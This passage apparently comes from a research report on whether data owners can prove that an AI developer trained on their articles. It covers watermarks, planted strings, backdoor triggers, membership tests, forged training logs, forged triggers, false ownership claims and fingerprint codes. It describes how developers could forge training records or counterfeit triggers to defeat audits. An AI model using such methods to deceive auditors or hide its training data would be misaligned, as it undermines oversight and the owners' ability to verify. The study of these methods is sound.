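They also limit what the developer can gain from a rare fact. Suppose an exclusive article reports a figure that could have been any of 1,000 equally likely numbers. A model not trained on the article would give the correct figure once in 1,000 tries. With ε at 1 and δ close to zero, a model trained on it would do so at most 2.7 times in 1,000. A developer that wanted the archive for its exclusives would lose most of the facts in them, along with any mark confined to a single article.

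## What the data owner cannot see

The fourth premise of the analogy is that the detector can examine what the thief took. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, could do this. It suspected that Google was showing its lyrics on search pages, so it made some apostrophes straight and others curly, in a pattern that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The same pattern then appeared on Google's pages, where anyone could check it.

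Genius still lost its suit, which alleged that LyricFind had copied its transcriptions and licensed them to Google. In *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022), the Second Circuit took the allegations as true, as courts must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case, so the apostrophe evidence was not contested. Music publishers, not Genius, licensed the right to display the lyrics. Genius had sued for breach of its website terms and for unfair competition, and the court held that federal law barred both claims because they were in substance copyright claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. A news publisher that owns the copyright in its articles would not face the same obstacle, but it would find it much harder to produce the evidence.

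The second developer's model contains parameters rather than pages of copied articles. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that a model's parameters hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, which are sometimes strong enough to reproduce a work. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its answers, while the London court in the Getty case found no copy in Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only where people can easily extract the work. A publisher whose mark shows up as a faint statistical bias could not meet that test, so it would have to prove that its work was copied into a training corpus it has never seen.

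### Four levels of access

How much the publisher can infer about the corpus depends on what the developer lets it measure. The table lists levels of access from most to least. A publisher with the model's parameters can also run every test in the rows below, because it can calculate losses and generate text itself.

| What the owner can obtain | Marks it can test for | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
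| The parameters | Secret directions in image features | None, since the owner runs the model |
| The loss on any text it submits | Random strings, trap sentences, STAMP, SPECTRA | 1,000 to rank one string among 999 alternatives |
| The likeliest next tokens | Green-list wording, secret responses to random prompts | One per token checked |
| Generated text only | Invented facts, word pairs, invisible replies, SLIM, triggers | 100 per invented attribute, 120 per SLIM passage, 20,000 for word pairs |

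A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives the publisher the top level of access. Commercial services give much less. In 2025, OpenAI's programming interface could list up to 20 likely tokens for each position in a chat model's answer, but did not return the loss on text the user supplied. Anthropic's returned only text. Chat services also treat whatever the publisher submits as a message to answer, so the model may predict a reply to an article instead of the article's next word.

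A publisher who sees only short lists of likely tokens can still run a rank test by counting how many tokens of each candidate string appear in the lists. The proof of the false-positive rate holds for any score, provided the publisher scores every candidate the same way. Using this cruder score only lowers the test's power.

The cost depends on the interface as well as the mark. If the publisher's ten million tokens are divided into articles of a thousand tokens each, checking them all for green-list wording would take 10,000 queries with an interface that scores a whole article at once. At one dollar per million tokens of input, that would cost $10. An interface that reveals only the next token would require ten million queries, each containing the article up to that point. The input would then total about five billion tokens and cost about $5,000.

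The publisher can then compare its key with a million others without paying for more queries, because a different key changes which tokens count as green but not the model's predictions. With random strings, each alternative needs its own query, and a p-value of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 100,000 candidates.

The developer can also read the queries. A publisher that repeatedly submits one strange string, or a picture with a trigger on it, shows the developer what to block. Another advantage of the rank test is that the publisher can conceal the true string by sending it among its alternatives in random order.

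### Between the training data and the answer

The publisher cannot tell from a negative result whether the developer never had the articles, removed the mark from them, or trained on them too few times for the mark to register. A positive result provides little information about how many articles the developer used, which could matter a great deal when a court sets damages. A model may show the same bias after many passes through a hundred articles as after fewer passes through a thousand.

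The publisher may also not know which model it is testing. A service can keep one product name while replacing the model behind it, or send easy and hard questions to different models. The rank test stays valid through such changes if the query order does not depend on which string is the true one. But if the publisher tests the true string in May and the alternatives in June, an update in between could make the true string stand out.

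Some services also filter what the model writes. A filter that blocks exact matches with the training data would stop the model from printing a planted string, though it would not change the probability the model assigns to that string. It would be less effective against an invented fact, because the model can state the fact in new words. *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues) notes that even when a filter stops all word-for-word repetition, the model can leak training text if users ask for it in a different style.

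A filter can even give the publisher evidence that the developer collected the articles, though not necessarily that it trained on them. If the service cuts off the true string but prints all 999 alternatives, the true string is probably on the filter's list.

A provider's own watermark also distorts the signal by changing word probabilities. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues added green-list watermarks to five language models and ran five membership tests on text the models had probably trained on. The watermarks lowered the tests' AUC by up to 16%.

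The watermark had a far larger effect on recitation. A passage of n tokens with perplexity P has a probability of P⁻ⁿ. In one 30-billion-parameter model, a watermark multiplied the lowest perplexity among the training excerpts by 5.1. That increase makes a 32-token passage 5.1³², or about 4 × 10²², times less likely to appear, so a publisher could not expect to see the model recite its trap sentence.

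These watermarks were probably much stronger than a provider would choose. The experiments normally set δ at 10, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 22,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a δ of 4 in their paraphrases, which multiplies the odds by about 55. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also improved one membership test by correcting for the watermark, but the correction requires knowing how the watermark works, and an outside publisher may not know that.

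### A post that surfaced within hours

Even a mark that appears clearly in an answer may not have come from training. Reddit's test post, which only Google's crawler could reach, turned up in Perplexity's answers within hours. No company could plausibly have trained and released a large model using the post in that time, but live search easily explains how the post appeared.

Reddit's complaint describes Perplexity's product as a database of retrieved material combined with another company's language model. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), which is critical of the suit, adds that users can choose among several underlying models. If one of those models repeated an old Reddit post from memory, without searching, the trace would point to whoever trained the model. That could be OpenAI or Google, which have licences from Reddit.

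Perplexity has also released its own models, which Techdirt describes as modified versions of models from Meta and Mistral. Modifying a model often means fine-tuning it, so Perplexity could have trained on Reddit posts even if, as it says, it does not train foundation models. According to the complaint, however, Perplexity told Reddit in 2024 that it used none of Reddit's content to train any AI model, a claim the test post can neither confirm nor refute.

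The post does fit the claims Reddit brought. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported at the end of July that Judge Paul Engelmayer had let the main claims proceed. They concern getting around SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated software off its results pages. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Reddit alleges Perplexity used a scraping tool to reach those pages and fed the extracts into its retrieval database. To win, Reddit has to show how Perplexity got the material, but not that anyone trained on it. Engelmayer dismissed the unfair competition claim for much the same reason that Genius lost.

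The suit is ongoing. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* that Reddit was facing counterclaims.

Retrieval can mislead a statistical test too. If the service silently places a marked article in the prompt, the model can copy the mark from there, and its loss on the true string will fall far below its loss on the alternatives. The publisher should turn search off and use a mark that appears only in the licensed files. It still has to trust that the provider's switch really disables search and that nobody has posted the licensed files online. Running a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection removes the doubt about search.

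### A training log that leaves the articles out

Even if the publisher overcomes all this and gets a convincing positive result, the second developer could answer with a record of its training in which the articles never appear. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how a developer could fabricate such a record, called a proof of repudiation, for a model that did train on the disputed data.

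A training log lists every batch of examples and the model's parameters before and after it. A checker can repeat a step and accept it if the recalculated parameters are within some tolerance of the recorded ones. The forger works through the log as follows:

1. It finds each batch that contains the disputed example.
2. It draws many other batches, 200 in the experiments, from the rest of the training data.
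3. It picks the one that would change the parameters most nearly as the original batch did.
4. It writes that batch into the log in place of the original.

Kong and colleagues forged logs for image classifiers with between 62,000 and 5.75 million parameters, rebuilt the models from those logs, and ran membership tests on them. The tests gave the same result on the rebuilt model as on the original for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and at least 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that nobody can "go-to-court" with a membership claim, because the forged log raises a reasonable doubt.

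That conclusion applies the criminal standard of proof. A publisher suing for copyright infringement or breach of contract in an American or English court only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. The forged log proves that someone could have produced nearly the same model without the articles, but not that this is the more likely explanation.

A random mark strengthens the reply. If the developer had trained without the articles, a random six-digit number would have had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ranking in the top ten. The forged log cannot change this probability, and it seems to explain the match only because the forger chose each substitute batch to imitate the effect of a marked one.

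The substitution also fails for unusual examples. Kong and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, no substitute produces the same change if every other example lies in one subspace and the disputed one lies outside it. Many planted marks are deliberately unusual, so it would be hard to find ordinary text that teaches a model the publisher's 80-character string. A wording mark might be easier to replace in any one batch, but the forger would have to do this for all 10,000 articles.

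A court could also have an expert check the log. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) concludes that existing forgeries are easy to detect because the substitute batches don't reproduce the original changes closely enough. Honest recalculation on different hardware also produces errors, but they are much smaller, so the expert can set a strict tolerance. However, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that forging becomes easier as batches grow and as the forger has more data to choose from. Developers of large language models use large batches and have plenty of data.

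To prevent forgery, *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes that a publicly verifiable random process choose the batches, so that the developer cannot assemble convenient ones afterwards. A developer could still keep near-duplicates that have the same effect as the disputed example, so the scheme also flags those. Neither safeguard helps if the developer has already trained the model in the ordinary way.

A developer is also unlikely to have kept a complete training log, because it would be so large. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training on ten trillion tokens in batches of ten million takes a million steps, so saving the weights at every step would take 140 petabytes. An expert would have to check a sample of the steps.

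Cryptographers hope to make handing over logs unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the private data behind it. In one scheme covered by the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer commits to its training data and final parameters, proves that training on the data produced those parameters, and later answers auditors' questions about both. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove which dataset a model trained on, and notes that approving the material a service retrieves does not show what its model was trained on.

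Proving the whole training process still takes too much computation for large language models, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its method instead certifies properties of the finished model. The developer cryptographically fixes the model's parameters, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. The proofs, which covered only parts of the calculation, took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model.

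This would suit a planted mark very well. The publisher could learn the model's loss on its true string and the alternatives, and be sure that no filter, search engine or change of version had affected the figures. If each of 1,000 strings needed a separate proof, the proofs for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 hours. But the developer has to cooperate, and a developer that trained on the articles without permission would probably cooperate only under a court order.

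### Opening the corpus

A court that can order the developer to do that can also order the developer to hand over the training data. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending American lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, most of them about training. In discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, owners can ask for the developer's datasets, download records and internal messages. Third parties have records too. Reddit subpoenaed Google and learned that the three scraping companies had opened about three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025, which no test post could have revealed.

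Discovery depends on how thoroughly the developer searches and how honestly it reports. Meta, the defendant in a copyright case, identified just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period in its training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that this "seems rather fanciful to me". The magazines' owners would have been in a stronger position if they could have shown that the model contained a detectable mark from a tenth issue.

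Disclosure laws give owners some information without a lawsuit, but much less than a lawsuit can. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for any generative AI system they offer to the public in the state. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the law covers, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, and whether it cleaned them. The law does not require a list of individual works, and OpenAI's summary names broad groups such as public material and data from partners.

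The publisher might therefore learn from the second developer's summary that the developer had collected news between certain dates, but not whose news it was. The publisher could at least use the dates to choose which years' marks to test for, and a description of the cleaning might suggest which of those marks had survived.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law, arguing that it compels speech and would expose trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and xAI argued its appeal on 18 November. As of 28 November, the appeals court had not ruled, and the law remained in force.

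The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but again not individual works. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce it from August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. If a publisher found its website on such a list, it would know that the developer had scraped the site, but not whether the developer also had the licensed files.

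Other proposals would shift more of the burden of proof to the developer. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena training records if they believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. A developer that refused would be presumed to have copied the work. A French Senate bill from December 2025 would presume use once some indication made it plausible, and the developer would have to show otherwise. Under either bill, a watermark would need to support only a suspicion, so a p-value of 1 in 1,000 might be enough, even if a final judgment would require stronger evidence.

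A mark remains useful once the publisher's experts can search the corpus, and it becomes much easier to find. They can search for a planted string directly, whether or not the model memorised it. They can also test the wording of the articles directly. If 60% of the tokens in a marked article are green when chance would give 50%, then 1,000 tokens give a z of (600 − 500)/15.8, or 6.3. One marked article in the corpus would be stronger evidence than testing the model could provide after a single pass through hundreds of them. The mark would also survive the loss of file names, web addresses and bylines, and it could distinguish the licensed files from the versions on the publisher's website, provided the publisher had marked only the licensed files.

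## Forged marks and false accusations

The third premise of the analogy is that only the key holder could have placed the mark. If this premise is false, someone could invent a claim against the second developer or plant evidence against it. An early attack disproved the premise for pictures without removing or damaging any mark.

### One picture, two owners

Craver, Memon, Yeo and Yeung showed in *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997) that anyone could claim ownership of any watermarked picture as long as marking had no standard procedure. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja, in *Digital Image Watermarking*, explain how this ambiguity attack defeats detectors that compare a suspect picture with the original, as NEC's does. Suppose the owner adds a mark a to the original picture O and publishes the result, P = O + a. A rival who has only P takes three steps:

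1. The rival draws a random mark of their own, b.
2. The rival subtracts b from P to get F = P − b, which looks the same to the eye.
3. The rival announces that F is the original and that P is their marked copy of it.

The difference between P and F is exactly b, so the rival's mark passes the test. A judge could try to settle the dispute by looking for each party's mark in the other's original, since a thief's "original" must come from a marked copy. But the difference between O and F is b − a, so the true original also seems to carry the rival's mark. If each mark is 1,000 random numbers added to the picture, the scores are about as follows.

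| Picture tested | Score for the owner's mark | Score for the rival's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Published picture | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| The other party's original | 22.4 | 22.4 |

All four scores are far above the threshold of 6, but that threshold keeps false alarms rare only if the mark is independent of the pictures the detector compares. Here the mark is not independent, because the rival made F out of b. A more robust mark would not help the owner, because the rival does not alter the published picture.

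A detector that works without the original makes a false claim harder, but the rival can still search for a mark that the picture already happens to contain. Ratakonda and his co-authors warn that this attack can exploit every input a claimant is free to choose. They suggest letting claimants choose only the starting number for a standard random number generator.

### Why non-invertible marks did not settle disputes

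Craver and his co-authors also proposed non-invertible schemes, which require the owner to compute the mark from the original with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The rival can then no longer pick b first and subtract it, because b has to be computed from the fake original.

Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003) explain in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* why this protects less than it seems to. The rival can keep making up originals and computing their marks until the detector finds one of those marks in the disputed picture. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average. At one in a billion, a computer making a million attempts a second would need about 17 minutes. *Watermarking and ownership problem* also questions whether marks can establish ownership, given the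 false-positive rates they achieve.

Adelsbach and his co-authors propose adding a trusted party's digital signature to the mark, so that a rival cannot compute even one valid mark without that party. They acknowledge that secure signatures can be thousands of bits long, while some marking schemes can carry only a few bits.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi, in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*, object that even when nobody can invert the mark, these schemes guarantee that the real author wins only if the real author takes part in the dispute. If two thieves argue over a picture, one of them may win, and the loser can refuse to pay on the grounds that the winner is also a cheat. Adelsbach and Sadeghi prefer to use timestamps to establish who had the work first, which makes non-invertibility unnecessary for that purpose.

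Dataset tests also don't establish who owns the data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* assumes that the accuser has certified proof of owning the dataset and treats checking that proof as a separate problem. Suppose a data broker copied the publisher's articles without permission, paraphrased them with its own key and put them online. The broker could correctly detect developers that trained on the paraphrases, even though it had no right to the articles.

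### Moving a genuine mark

A copy attack transfers a real mark to something the mark's owner never marked. In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000) filtered a marked picture to estimate its mark, then adapted the estimate to another picture and added it. They didn't need the key or knowledge of the marking method, and the attack worked very well on commercial and non-commercial schemes.

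How hard a text watermark is to forge depends on the type of mark. Anyone who notices a random identifier can paste it into another article. A forger without the key would find it much harder to give an unrelated article the publisher's green-list bias, but can always copy a whole marked passage.

Cryptographic protection against forgery does not prevent an attacker from copying marked text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines a watermark as unforgeable if an attacker cannot produce text that passes verification without including a passage close to genuinely marked text they have seen. A copied article therefore passes verification without breaking this guarantee, and it is enough to support a false accusation.

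### Three ways to accuse the wrong developer

A publisher could claim that the marked text was in the training data, that it came from the licensed copy, or that its use breached the licence. These attacks affect each claim differently.

A dishonest claimant can also search for a key after the model is trained. They collect a large sample of the second developer's output and test a million green-list keys on it. The best key will typically have a p-value of around one in a million by luck. The claimant then uses that key to paraphrase an archive and pretends to have published the result years ago. This is the ambiguity attack from image watermarking, applied to a model. The claim fails because the marked text did not exist when the developer trained the model.

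Some tests can be forged without a search. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, describe a way for a company to recognise copies of its own language model. The company asks a suspect model 192 questions with two possible answers each, and a secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. If the model is a copy, the resulting bits spell the owner's identity. An unrelated model that answered at random would pass about twice in 10³³ tests. But a claimant who assigns the 0s and 1s after seeing the answers can make any model's answers spell any name.

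**Copying marked text into another corpus.** A rival news site copies marked articles from the publisher's website, adds them to its own archive and licenses the archive to the second developer. The marked text was in the training data, but it did not come from the licensed copy, and nobody breached the licence. If the rival had copied only the random identifier into its own stories, the claim that the developer trained on the publisher's articles would also be false, even though the identifier was in the training data.

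Someone can plant the licensed text by posting the licensee's marked files on the open web, where another developer collects them along with millions of other pages. That developer did train on marked text from the licensed copy, but a claim of breach against it fails. It signed no agreement and may not have known where the text came from. The licensee may be in breach if it posted the files, but not necessarily if a hacker stole them.

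The publisher could also plant the files itself and then accuse every developer that picks them up. If it posted them on 30 websites, the test result could be stronger than if a thief had trained on the stolen files once, unless the developer removed the duplicates. Hiding a meaningless string in the page's code, as Zhang, Das and colleagues advise, does not stop someone who deliberately copies the whole page.

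### Counterfeit triggers

An accused developer can use forgery to create doubt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, consider a developer that really did train on an image collection with a backdoor mark, which teaches a classifier to give a chosen answer when it sees a secret trigger. After the accusation, the developer makes a second trigger:

1. It finds the marked pictures in the published collection by looking for unusual fine detail.
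2. It gives them to its own model to learn which answer the trigger produces.
3. It trains a clean model on the remaining pictures.
4. It trains a small image generator to turn random noise into a new trigger that affects both models as the original does.

The developer then presents the new trigger as evidence that the owner's is not unique.

Li and colleagues tried this on six kinds of mark, two image collections and two types of classifier, with 10% of the pictures marked. On CIFAR-10, their search for marked pictures was about 90% accurate for simple patches and over 99% accurate for the other kinds. The forged triggers produced the chosen answer for 87 to 100% of pictures, compared with 81 to 100% for the originals. When the mark was a small block in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the p-values for one classifier were 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ with the real trigger and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷³ with the forgery.

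They also prove that a forgery that produces the same responses as the original will pass any test that examines only responses. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so the experiments are the more important evidence.

The forgery shows how easily someone can make a trigger for a finished model. A trigger is therefore weak evidence, whoever presents it, unless someone can establish that it existed before the model. The forgery does not show that the developer is innocent, since the owner's trigger still works on the developer's model and has no effect on a clean one.

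Li and colleagues suggest that owners publish a timestamped hash of the trigger before release. Owners could also use several marks with different triggers and answers, or teach the model a more complicated response, they suggest. They tested their attack only against single marks. They report that forgeries get worse when the search for marked pictures is less than about 80% accurate.

### Triggers that work on models nobody has trained yet

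A timestamp stops a claimant from fitting a trigger to an existing model, but some triggers work on almost any model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied schemes for proving that one company's model is a stolen copy of another's. These schemes protect models instead of data, but many rely on secret inputs and expected answers, as backdoor marks do.

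In an honest claim, the accuser registers its model and a set of secret pictures, usually with wrong labels, and gets a timestamp. A judge later checks whether the suspect model gives enough of those pictures their registered labels. Liu and colleagues describe a dishonest accuser that uses adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make classifiers give wrong answers. Such pictures often fool other models trained for the same task. The accuser adjusts them until they fool several models it has trained itself, registers them and waits for someone else to release a model. *FIT-Print* (2025), which proposes a defence, calls this a false claim attack.

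The table shows how often independent models gave the registered labels in tests of five schemes. The accuser and the suspect used different model designs and training data. The threshold is a compromise between the scores of independent models and those of real copies.

| Suspect model | Registered labels matched | Threshold, depending on the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 69 or 94% | 29 to 62% |
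| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | 73 or 88% | 24 to 65% |
| Amazon's Rekognition service | 68% | 3 to 56% |

Every false claim passed, including those against a sixth scheme that uses a different score. A stricter threshold, based only on real copies, stopped some of them. Making the pictures took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the helper models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train some independent models and reject any set of pictures that makes them look stolen too. The judge would have to limit how many claims each accuser can bring, or accusers could gradually learn to get past those models. Alternatively, the judge could choose the secret pictures. Suspects can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. This lowered the match rate on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training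 3 to 30 times slower.

A dishonest data owner could use the same trick by registering a trigger that fools most classifiers, or by claiming to have randomly drawn an identifier such as 123456, to which most language models assign a high probability. A timestamp proves when the owner fixed the key, but not that the owner chose it at random, which the bound on false positives requires.

### Committing to the key and the test

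A commitment lets the publisher prove later that it fixed the key before releasing the articles, without revealing the key at the time. Hong and colleagues give a simple version for model owners, which the publisher could adapt as follows:

1. The publisher draws the key by a fixed procedure that uses a random number from an outside source, so that it cannot choose a convenient key.
2. It writes down the key, the detector, the threshold, the way it will generate comparison keys and a hash of the marked files, which would no longer match if anyone altered them.
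3. It adds a long secret random number, computes a hash of everything together and has a trusted service timestamp the result.
4. In a dispute, it gives the verifier all the material. The verifier recomputes the hash, checks the date, confirms that the released articles carry the mark and runs the test as written.

The long random number keeps the key secret. Without it, anyone who knew the rest of the record could hash all billion possible nine-digit identifiers until one matched.

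The record needs to include the whole test because a claimant with a fixed key could still adjust the threshold or the detector after seeing the results. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends the same for model audits, along with fixing any correction for multiple tests in advance. It also recommends treating the outcome as inconclusive if several claimants pass or if the mark conflicts with other evidence of where the model came from.

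This procedure stops the claimant who searches for a key afterwards and the developer who forges a trigger. It also stops the rival with a fake original, provided the owner timestamped the real one before publishing anything. Otherwise, a scraper could register the articles before their author does and have the earlier claim.

A claimant could also timestamp a thousand keys and later reveal only the one that fits. The verifier makes this difficult by checking the released articles, because a key the claimant never used leaves no mark in them. This check is less useful for data taggants and the secret prompts in *Winter Soldier*, because those keys never appear in the released data. For such marks, the claimant would have to register a single set of keys for each collection and include every key in the test.

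### The planted copy passes every check

Even a valid commitment does not protect a developer that innocently collected planted files, and it makes the accusation more convincing. The publisher did draw the key at random before release, the articles carry the mark, and the developer trained on them.

To decide whether a developer stole the files or collected them innocently, a court needs evidence of how the developer got them. The corpus may record the web address of each document, and web archives may show when a public copy appeared. The publisher can also search the web regularly for its licensed files and record what it finds, but it could miss copies that were on private servers or were quickly deleted.

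*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cryptographic record of a training run. The developer can add entries to the record but can't change earlier ones. Someone with access to both the model and its training data could use the record to check whether the developer had trained on a particular sample. A developer facing a claim based on a key search could use it to clear itself. In the planted case, however, the record would confirm that the developer had trained on the marked articles.

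### When the key is spent

Proving a claim can make the mark easier to remove. Adelsbach and Sadeghi point out that a judge who receives the key to an ordinary watermark could use it to remove the mark from other copies. If the publisher reveals its key in open court, every developer can do the same. A developer could score each document in a ten-trillion-token corpus with the green-list key, find the publisher's articles and rewrite only those, avoiding the cost of rewriting the whole corpus.

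Anyone with the key can write new marked text and post it online for developers to collect. Once the key has been disclosed, a positive test is good evidence only against models that can be shown to have existed before the disclosure, such as models whose parameters the developer had already published.

Testing for some marks reveals them before any court case, because the test puts a trigger or a random string in the developer's query logs. Even if the publisher hides the true string among alternatives, a cautious developer could block them all. In reading mode, a green-list test sends only the articles, so the key stays secret until the publisher shows someone how it scored the answers.

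The publisher could ask the court to have an expert run the test in confidence. It could also divide its 10,000 articles into 20 batches with separate keys, timestamp all the keys at the start and reveal one per dispute. Each test would then use a twentieth of the text. If the score grew with the square root of the number of tokens, it would fall from 6.3 for the whole archive to 1.4 for one batch, which is too weak to support an accusation.

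Adelsbach and Sadeghi solve this with zero-knowledge detection. Before publishing, the owner timestamps commitments to the original, the mark and the key. The owner then proves to the judge that the disputed work contains the committed mark, without revealing the original, the mark or the key. When they wrote, Adelsbach and Sadeghi knew of only one detection method that met their definition.

For a dataset watermark, the judge could record the suspect model's answers, and the publisher could prove that its committed key scores high on them. The proof would also have to cover the comparison keys. Otherwise, the publisher could choose ones that score unusually low, and the developer could not tell.

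## Giving each licensee a differently marked copy

A timestamped key can help prove that the second developer trained on the publisher's marked text, but a licensor usually also wants to know whose copy the text came from. Suppose any of the publisher's five licensees could have passed the articles on. If all five received the same mark, a positive test would not show which one did, so each copy needs its own fingerprint. Film studios have the same problem when they send out copies of a film before its release.

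### How a leaked film identifies its recipient

Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe how a distributor can mark a film. The distributor cuts the film into short segments and makes two versions of each, labeled 0 and 1, which look the same to a viewer. Every recipient gets a different sequence of versions. Twenty segments allow 2²⁰, or just over a million, different copies. If a copy leaks, the distributor reads its sequence and looks up the recipient.

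Recipients can defeat this simple design by colluding. Three of them can compare their copies, find the segments that differ, and choose a version of each so that the mixture matches none of their own copies. If the studio has sent out nearly a million copies, the mixture probably matches one that an innocent person received.

Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied how to assign sequences that still identify a culprit after such a comparison. They relied on the marking assumption that colluders cannot change the mark in any position where all their copies agree. This assumption depends on the value constraint, because comparing copies reveals nothing at those positions and damaging the whole film to be safe would make it worthless.

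### Tardos's code

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, used this assumption to build a code whose length is roughly the square root of Boneh and Shaw's. It works as follows:

1. For each position, the distributor draws a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each recipient gets version 1 at that position with probability p, and version 0 otherwise.
3. When a leaked copy turns up, the distributor looks at the positions where it has version 1. A recipient who was given version 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one who was given version 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)).
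4. The distributor accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

Sharing a rare version counts for most. With p at 0.01, a match adds about 10 points and a mismatch subtracts only 0.1.

To resist c colluders with a probability ε of accusing any particular innocent recipient, the original code needs 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ positions, where the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and an ε of 1 in 1,000, ln(1,000) is 6.9, which rounds up to 7, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 7 = 6,300 positions. The threshold is 20c⌈ln(1/ε)⌉, which is 420 points in this example.

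An innocent recipient's score averages zero, with a standard deviation of at most √6,300, or 79, so the threshold of 420 is more than five standard deviations away. The three colluders' scores add up to about 6,300/π, or 2,000, on average, which is about 670 each, so at least one of them almost certainly passes the threshold. The average total comes entirely from positions where the three copies agree and the colluders have to leave the mark alone, so it doesn't depend on which version they choose where the copies differ.

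The number of positions needed grows quickly with the number of colluders and slowly with the number of recipients. Nine colluders would require 56,700 positions. To keep the chance of accusing anyone innocent among a million recipients at 1 in 1,000, the distributor has to set ε at one in a billion. This raises the requirement for three colluders only to 18,900 positions.

*Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues) notes that Tardos proved his result for seven or more colluders, so the figure of 6,300 illustrates the formula but does not have the full guarantee. The paper also found that typical uses need a code only about a fifth as long. *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes* (Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik, 2007) presents a later design that needs about π²c²ln(1/ε) positions. The table applies these savings to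 the same example, and its film lengths use the first paper's figure of about seven positions per minute of video.

| Version of the code | Positions | Length of film needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original | 6,300 | 15 hours |
| Blayer and Tassa, by proof | About 1,600 | Under 4 hours |
| Adjusted for typical uses | About 1,300 | 3 hours |
| Symmetric version | About 610 | An hour and a half |
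| Blayer and Tassa, in simulations | Under 400 | Under an hour |

Part of the saving comes from letting more pirates escape. Blayer and Tassa argue that a distributor can accept missing them half the time or more, because pirates tend to repeat their actions. But a publisher whose archive leaks once may not get another chance to catch the pirate.

### When a model is trained on the copies

The marking assumption fails if the licensee can rewrite the articles. A paraphraser changes the wording everywhere, including where all the copies agree, so the licensee does not need a second copy for comparison. If rewriting scrambled those positions at random, the colluders' expected total would fall from 2,000 to zero. Marks in names, dates and figures could survive milder rewriting, but a news publisher can safely vary few facts.

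Combining copies also works differently in training. Colluding film pirates combine copies to try to hide the marks in them, and the pirated film has only one version of each segment. A model can learn from both versions. *Leave No TRACE* describes a model fine-tuned on medical questions marked with one key and mathematics problems marked with another. Each key gave a strong result on its own dataset, with p-values of about 10⁻¹²⁸ and 10⁻⁴⁴, and no signal on the other. A publisher that found two licensees' marks in one model would learn that both copies had probably contributed.

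However, those were two different datasets. Two versions of the same article have different words in nearly the same context, so the model has to divide its probability between them. Reading mode records only the most likely token, so each key would probably lose much of its evidence. STAMP's loss comparison might do better, since the model could predict both released versions unusually well.

Deduplication could also mix the copies by accident. If a developer obtained two copies that differed only in a short string, its deduplication software might keep one version of each article and discard the other. The developer would then train on a mixture of the two copies, much like the mixtures film pirates make on purpose.

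### Reading thousands of positions through a model

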